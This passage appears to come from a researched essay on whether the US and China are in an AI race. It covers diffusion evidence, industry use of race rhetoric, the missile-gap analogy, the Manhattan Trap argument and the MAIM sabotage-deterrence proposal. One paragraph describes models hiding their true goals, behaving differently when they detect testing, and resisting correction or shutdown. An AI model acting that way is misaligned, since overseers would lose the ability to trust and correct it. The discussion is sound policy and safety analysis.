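In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, applies this kind of thinking to the United States and China. He divides their competition into developing the best models, controlling chips and data centres, influencing the technology and standards that other countries use, and building AI into physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in another.

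Kahl therefore thinks the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins outright. The United States would keep the best models and the most profitable services built on them. China would sell slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world, and would do better at putting AI into machines and infrastructure. Kahl thought President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China made this division more likely. He wants Washington to prepare for a long competition and to work with Beijing on shared risks.

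The American half of the forecast has held up well. In January 2026 Kahl wrote that American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. The December estimate from 80,000 Hours shows an even wider gap, though it may not count the same things. Kahl also wrote that the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones at drafting text, translating documents and writing routine code. That matters a great deal for diffusion, because most offices need routine work done cheaply and rarely need the best model. The evidence for the Chinese half of the forecast is weaker.

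### What the adoption figures show

People who hold this view most often cite figures on robots. The Cipher Brief cites the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, for the claim that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. TIME's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* puts China's share in 2025 at over half for industrial robots and over 80% for humanoid ones. China does about 30% of the world's manufacturing, so its factories are buying far more robots than their share of output would suggest. But most industrial robots weld or lift by following a fixed program, without the kind of AI that the United States and China are racing to build. The figures show that Chinese manufacturers automate readily and have a lot of machinery that might later benefit from AI, but not that they use more AI now.

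The humanoid figure reflects expectations about the future more than what the robots can do now. TIME itself says the technology for adaptable humanoids is not yet mature. China is installing them anyway because whoever has more robots at work collects more data for training the next ones. Beijing, Wuhan and Shanghai are among the cities opening sites where robots practise.

The Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* quotes China's energy administration as reporting a record 315 gigawatts of new solar capacity and a record 119 gigawatts of new wind capacity in a single year. Those figures are maximum outputs. If solar plants produce about a seventh of their maximum over a year and wind farms about a quarter, the new plants would average roughly 75 gigawatts, still enough for dozens of the largest data centres. The post argues that a country with spare power can make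 up for worse chips by running more of them. But China also has too few chips, so power would give it an advantage in AI only if that shortage ended, though it already gives China an advantage in electric factories and vehicles.

Open-weight models are the best evidence that Chinese AI is spreading abroad. By the time of the Cipher Brief article, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. Downloads overstate use, since one developer may download the same model many times and some copies are never used. The derived models are better evidence, because each took effort to build. Asia Society adds data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Chinese models held four of the top six places there by use in April 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about low prices than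 large companies do, and many large companies buy directly from American developers.

Widespread use of Chinese models does not mean that China gets the benefit. According to Observatorio Global's *China is running multiple AI races*, a summary from a Mexican university, Airbnb's chief executive has said its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb is an American company, so on the diffusion view most of the economic gain goes to the United States. Alibaba may gain cloud customers or influence over technical standards, but it earns nothing from the download itself.

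Counts of chatbot users are the least informative of these figures because they don't measure what people do with the chatbots. The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance's Doubao passed 100 million daily users, about 7% of China's population. Narayanan's slides give a better measure for the United States, where about 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those shares were measured before AI agents became common and are probably higher now.

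The Cipher Brief also mentions that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. But the institute bases its ranking on highly cited research papers, so it is evidence about invention, which people who hold this view consider less important than use. They need a comparison of how much work AI does in each country, industry by industry, and none of them offers one.

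### If AI can do the adopting

The main reply to the diffusion view is that sufficiently capable AI could itself do the work of redesigning organisations, which owners and engineers had to do when factories adopted electric motors. Aschenbrenner's version is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads the manuals, asks colleagues questions and does the job. The company would not need to reorganise around it. If existing companies were still too slow, new ones staffed mostly by AI could take their customers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, makes a related objection. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but if machines replace brain power too, it is hard to see where people would move next. Past technologies would then be a poor guide, even if AI's early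 effects looked just as gradual.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the dispute as a question about how far AI will go. They write that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous spending at the frontier. If progress is limited and uneven, with systems that excel at code but struggle with judgement or physical work, they think countries should put adoption first. They advise governments to choose the more likely case and test their policies against the more dangerous one.

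Proponents of the diffusion view have two answers. One is that self-improvement will be slower than people expect. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as a laboratory adds agents and compute to a problem, they increasingly duplicate each other's work, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. The other is that faster progress would not help much. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists obstacles a company would still face, including court cases, legal compliance, political opposition and old computer systems, and complains that people dismiss these by citing competitive pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, adding that many of the limits on AI's power lie, and should lie, outside the AI system.

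Some of the limits on how fast AI spreads are choices. A government can't build a factory or finish a drug trial early by passing a law, but it can waive licences and liability rules, and it will be more tempted to if it thinks a rival is doing so. In a war it might waive them within weeks. The race could therefore still cause harm if countries accepted the diffusion view, because they might rush to put unreliable AI into hospitals and power grids instead of rushing to train the next model.

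Results from 2026 have strengthened the reply's first premise, that AI can do research. In their September 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. A year later, Amodei attributed a sharp acceleration mainly to AI's help in building its successors. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, concluded from OpenAI's account of its own research that coding agents took off there in 2026. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

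These results are weaker evidence on whether the bottlenecks will ease. Mathematics has almost no bottlenecks, because a computer can check a proof and nobody needs a licence to publish one. Software has only slightly more, because tests catch many mistakes and the people building the tools are also their first users. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of bottlenecks would therefore predict rapid change in both fields. Still, software is a big enough industry that a shift within a year or two should raise doubts for anyone who expects change to take decades in every sector.

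It is harder to argue that bottlenecks will vanish in robotics. Better models can quickly make a robot more capable, but somebody still has to manufacture each robot, pay for it, install it and make it safe to work beside. A country that already makes and installs most of the world's robots would have a head start in this work, even if its rival made the best software for them.

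## The view that the race is exaggerated, and what China is pursuing

Kahl and Ding accept that the United States and China are competing over AI and ask what would count as winning. Other researchers agree that China wants to be strong in AI, but see little sign that it is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States in order to dominate the world. They think the idea of such a race caught on in Washington partly because it suited companies that wanted government contracts and lighter regulation.

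### From Beijing's 2017 plan to a proposed Manhattan Project

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for AI development up to 2030. English accounts differ over how ambitious it was. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) gives the goal as making China "the world leader in A.I.", while *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, has "a world leader". Both translations are defensible because Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the".

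American defence circles took the plan as a challenge. A sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

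Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety. They thought the talk had some basis, since China had announced ambitious goals and companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

Official bodies then began to repeat the story. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, and some of Biden's officials began to worry that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

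In November 2024 another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, published 32 recommendations to Congress. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the top one was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had warned seven years earlier that China had such a programme, but the commission offered little evidence of one. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces.

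The commission has since shifted its emphasis. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists no AGI project among the priorities of the 2025 report, although one recommendation on advanced technology is in a classified annex. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) attributes China's advantage to combining open-weight models with data from its factories, and warns that controls on training chips might not stop China from building on that advantage. This account is close to the diffusion view and very different from one of a crash programme to reach AGI first.

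### What companies used the story for

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026) traces the race argument through public records such as advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, together with the policies that people making the argument wanted. It concludes that the tech industry has used the argument to pursue export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of the 2018 warning, wrote it with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu set out much of the evidence in her Transformer article.

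In 2018, for example, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. According to the website, the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

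Defence companies had more direct reasons to make the argument. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

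The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy. It thinks race talk has grown from an occasional talking point into a settled position shared by government, the military and industry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

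Appealing to the race with China does not always defeat AI regulation. In 2025 industry groups argued, including in advertisements, that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation was vital to that race, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

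The study cannot separate the argument's influence from other influences. It shows that companies talked about China and often got what they asked for, but the Pentagon would probably have spent more on AI anyway because the technology was improving quickly.

Some of the people who turned the story of a race into policy also had no commercial interest in it. Jason Matheny, whom Liu names among the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that influenced Biden's officials, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, though the foundation had close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Liu's article discloses.

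Politicians of both parties make the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senator Jim Banks called AI "a moral race for our country" in June 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Many of these people probably believe what they say.

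A more serious problem for the race argument is that people use it to justify opposite policies. Anthropic says that winning requires the United States to sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia says it requires selling more. Saying that a measure will help to beat China is therefore not enough to justify it.

### One runner, or no finish line

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a broader case in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He calls this fiction dangerous because governments that believe it may start the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes a similar argument, that a race needs at least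 two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the national security website Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a different argument, which would hold even if China were racing as hard as it could. Like Anthropic and Asia Society, they reject the idea that the contest has a finish line. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to conquer the rival or permanently disable it, and that a politician who wants that should say so openly.

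They also think that speeding up can help a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was effective, which had been the main uncertainty. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to manufacturing know-how that is hard to copy, whereas AI ideas spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. But the best AI chips depend on that same lithography. AI ideas may spread while the American advantage in computing power persists, and that could be enough to keep China some months behind.

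They allow one possible exception to their argument, self-improving AI whose gains keep accelerating. They expect diminishing returns instead, and think shortages of hardware and electricity would let rivals catch up. They published this in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer, so the exception deserves more weight now than they gave it.

### The missile gap

Rendall and colleagues compare AI lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain from the response. The best-known American case is the missile gap of about 1960.

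The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which would operate most new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States was falling behind. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret flights over Soviet territory, but he didn't want to reveal the flights.

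In September 1961, after satellite photographs became available, the agencies revised their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now think there were about four. The United States already had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour.

The American build-up went ahead anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had built up its own force by then and soon had more, and the 1972 arms agreement allowed it about 1,600. In a 1967 speech, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also described how each side's precautions provoked the other's.

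Belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the arms race. Kennedy's officials doubted the gap within weeks of taking office, and the Soviet build-up was partly a response to humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the case shows how a contest that one side had mostly imagined could become real within a decade. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet missiles, whereas Chinese officials rarely boast about racing to superintelligence.

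The Air Force stood to gain from belief in a missile gap, which was a good reason to check its figures, but only photographs showed that they were wrong. Similarly, a company that profits from talk of an AI race could still be right about China, and the only way to find out is to look at what China is doing.

### What Beijing pays for

China's main national programme for AI is the AI+ initiative, which aims to use AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care. According to Transformer, its blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In it, the State Council calls for more than 70% of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only cautiously, with a promise to "explore development paths". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI" and has less of the sense of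 a historic threshold.

These documents are public, so a secret programme wouldn't appear in them. Beijing's handling of computing power is better evidence, because it means giving something up. Liu, in her Transformer article, sees no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to reach AGI would need. Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington allowed its sale. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears depending on American supplies. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington doesn't look like a determined racer here either, since it agreed to sell the chips.

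Beijing does spend heavily on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for the industry, about $140 billion over five years. The yearly average is less than a twentieth of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. The same paper cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. That suggests the government regards them as strategic assets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it sees AI simply as a tool for economic growth.

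### What Chinese developers want

Some Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. DeepSeek's slogan is "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Kyle Chan's Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots. They are important exceptions because Alibaba and DeepSeek are two of the leading Chinese developers.

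The Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI have much smaller budgets than their American competitors. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhipu, whose chief executive has also spoken of pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

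Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because Chinese companies have less capital and American controls limit the chips they can buy. When they can get more chips, they often do. They have rented Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and other countries, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which covers the commission's 2026 report. In *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Rosen (2026), who has no doubt that the race is real, quotes the chairman of a House committee calling chip smuggling "a pervasive threat". Smuggling shows that Chinese companies want more compute than they can legally get, but not that they are racing to AGI, because companies that only wanted to serve their existing customers would want more too.

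The commission also reported that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. This is good evidence of military competition, which hardly anyone disputes, but a military could want such chips for better targeting software and drones without planning to build superintelligence.

Chinese scientists also disagree with Americans, and with one another, about how to reach AGI. The usual view in Silicon Valley is that training language models with more and more compute will produce it. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The Five-Year Plan makes "embodied AI", meaning AI-driven robots and other machines, a target industry. Most readers see this as industrial policy, but if Zhu and Yao are right, it is also AGI research,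 and Americans who count only language models and data centres are missing part of the Chinese effort.

Overall, the evidence counts against a state-led Chinese race to AGI. It also counts against the claim that the race is purely American, because at least a few strong Chinese companies are competing with less money and fewer chips.

### How Beijing reacted in September 2026

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing AI development while keeping China behind. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports the Chinese responses. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Commerce Ministry rejected American complaints about distillation and accused the United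 States of seeking a monopoly.

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He wrote that American companies' models could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also feared that hostile forces would use AI against China's political system and ideology. The officials KPBS quotes were afraid of American attacks and of losing access to technology, and none of them spoke of reaching AGI first. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society thinks each country wants to make sure the other cannot cut it off.

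American hawks can explain these statements without changing their minds. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and so gains by slowing others down while it speeds up. It predicts that Beijing would sign rules and ignore them, while American companies mostly obeyed. On this theory, Chinese officials would call for cooperation whether they meant it or not, so their statements can't settle the question. But the theory also implies that China would be speeding up as fast as it could, which is hard to reconcile with the import limits on H200 chips. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, which may provide better evidence of what Beijing will accept.

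### Whether China could start racing

Even if China is not racing to AGI now, it may join the race later. Chen wrote about existing models, and officials who fear those have more reason to want their own as the models improve. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a paper from a research firm that follows China's economy, describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson think that believing in a race can cause one, because each country's investment looks like aggression to the other. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection give a similar warning in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

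China could quickly give one AI project much more computing power by pooling what the country already has. Suppose the United States has 16 units of computing power and China has one, in line with the 80,000 Hours estimate. If the largest American developer controls a fifth of the American total, it has 3.2 units. If the largest Chinese developer controls a quarter of the Chinese total, it has 0.25, or about a thirteenth as much. Pooling all of China's computing power in one project would raise that to nearly a third without any new chips. These shares are only illustrative, and pooling would take computing power away from the businesses that AI+ is supposed to help. But a government that came to believe in a decisive advantage might accept that, and it could make the decision within months.

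Americans who want to avoid provoking a race therefore need a way to tell if one begins. A central computing project or a sudden end to the limits on chip imports would be a sign. So would a general move by Chinese companies to stop publishing their models' weights, although a company might do that to earn more money, as Alibaba may have done with Qwen4-Max. Analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs in 1961 and can find large data centres in them today, but the photographs don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

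## The view that no state can safely win

If China did start racing, it would probably be because its leaders had come to share Aschenbrenner's belief that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the rest. Some researchers accept that belief for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be disastrous even for the country in front. The more one country stands to gain by winning, the more its rivals stand to lose, and the further they will go to stop it. Supporters of racing can't rebut this argument by pointing to the high stakes, because it already assumes them.

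### The Manhattan Trap

The most careful version of this view is Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), named after proposals for an American superintelligence project modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. The paper takes two assumptions that any argument for a race needs and works out what else follows from them, without trying to predict whether superintelligence is coming.

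One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, military ability would have to rise very quickly, because otherwise other countries would keep up with projects of their own, or would see what was coming and interfere. The new weapons would also have to defeat existing deterrents, including nuclear ones (see "Whether a lead in AI can be turned into military superiority").

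The other assumption is that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive. People who favor racing need this assumption because they argue that China will otherwise get there first, and a Chinese government with no idea what superintelligence could do would not be a competitor.

Together, these points make an American project nearing completion look to Beijing like the end of China's independence. Once the project succeeds it is too late to respond, so Beijing's best chance is to attack the data centres and chip factories beforehand. It might use hackers or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. That would be a terrible gamble, but on the racers' assumptions the alternative is to be permanently at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that had fallen behind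 regularly went to war.

China might prefer to steal the research, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Poor security in the United States would let China keep up by spying, but security good enough to stop the spies would leave China only the option of force, and a project concentrated in a few guarded places is easier to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack a US project to build superintelligence. China might not have recognized what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size needs so much electricity, construction and equipment that China would probably find out. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

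They dismiss the possibility of an unaware China too quickly. The United States might race because it expected China to take superintelligence seriously only later, and hoped to finish first. This may be close to the real situation, since Beijing's limits on chip imports suggest that it has heard the claims about superintelligence and isn't acting on them. But the plan needs China to stay unconvinced, which is harder when the American president tells journalists that whoever wins AI wins.

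If nobody attacks and the project succeeds, the United States still has to control the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is to fail at this, but they argue that the risk is greater if AI does give a decisive advantage, for two reasons. A system that can defeat any army can also defeat its owner's army. And the very fast progress that would make a lead decisive would leave little time to develop methods of control, which might not work on a far more capable generation of AI.

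Success would also threaten American democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Congress and voters would also find it hard to supervise a rushed, secret project. This is a problem for advocates of racing, who usually want America to win in order to save democracy from authoritarian rule.

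The argument applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a general technological lead, so their argument mostly doesn't apply to the weaker case for leadership that Anthropic made in May. It applies in part to Amodei, though. They quote his 2024 hope that democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think this hope gives Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to worry.

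### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from weaker premises. Their argument requires only that governments think a decisive advantage might be possible. They describe three dangers in a race: a state's rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

The United States has the least to fear from being overtaken because it has far more computing power. But at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite expect spies to make any lead short-lived. For China, which is behind, the most obvious danger is losing. A Chinese government that believed in the race might therefore try harder to stop it than to win it.

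A race could lead to war even if nobody ever built superintelligence. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that feared losing its arsenal might automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, meant to allow retaliation even if the leadership had been killed, is a partial precedent.

AI also makes it harder for governments to judge who is stronger. A rival's unreleased models are secret, and tests of the released ones are imprecise. Two governments could go to war because each expected to win, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China and the United States might fight over even without a race.

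The danger of losing control has no real parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they mostly don't know why a model behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Testing doesn't reliably show which goal a model has, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A superintelligent system might resist correction even if it weren't hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

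Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The survey shows that many researchers take the problem seriously, though surveys are a poor way to measure the risk itself. However large the problem is, a race would make it harder to solve by leaving less time for safety work, drawing money and people away from that work, and making the two countries less willing to share what they learn.

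Racing governments may also accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

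### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would not let a race run to its end. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. His co-authors, Schmidt and Wang, had both promoted the race. Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission that called for much higher military spending on AI, and Wang paid for the "AI War" advertisement two months before the paper came out. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

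Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this won't try. They present MAIM more as a description of the position the great powers are already in than as a proposal, and they want governments to recognise that position and keep it stable.

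The threat has a ladder of steps, each more serious than the one before:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
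4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants with missiles or other weapons.
5. The conflict spreads to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could do enough damage with the lower steps of escalation that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Sabotage is easier to hide because training a model is unpredictable and often gives poor results even without interference.

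The name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings for AI, in which governments would agree not to fortify their biggest data centres and would build them far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people. They also think fortification would be a poor investment, because building underground takes three to five times as long, would raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

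The comparison is weaker for punishment. A leader who starts a nuclear war expects to lose the country, whereas a leader whose AI project is sabotaged loses some money and a number of months. Suppose a government values global dominance at $10 trillion, each attempt to achieve it costs $100 billion, and the government expects rivals to wreck nine out of ten attempts. An attempt is then worth $1 trillion on average, ten times its cost. To deter that government, rivals would have to threaten something much worse than a failed project, which means the most severe steps on the escalation ladder.

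### Whether the threat would deter anyone

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and are believed when they threaten to, but critics doubt all three conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy. They write that an agency could spy on most AI companies with only one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging program. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, which AI systems might one day carry out without revealing trade secrets. Spies could probably establish that a project existed, but they would find it harder to tell when it had become dangerous, because companies use the same chips, staff and models to serve ordinary customers and to automate AI research.

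In September, Amodei said publicly that AI was speeding up the development of its successors, the kind of progress that MAIM's proposers expect rivals to resist. China's visible response was to complain and agree to talks. This is only weak evidence that MAIM is not yet in force, because any sabotage could have been secret.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and point to a split among specialists, with Hendrycks and colleagues on one side. Those with different views include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls in the title of his essay for changes to MAIM so that it meets the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues' model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a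 thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to install many more, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence while governments work out how to verify each other's conduct. But keeping sabotage secret weakens deterrence, because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run has not learned that its rival will stop it, and will try again.

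Doubts about credibility are more serious. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who write in its title that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Among the views Patell and Guest describe, Burdette and his colleagues think preventive war least likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it most likely.

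Some history supports those who doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, however, point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in its rival's favour than advanced AI might bring. They think an attack would be much more likely if it became obvious that a rival's AI was improving itself at a runaway pace.

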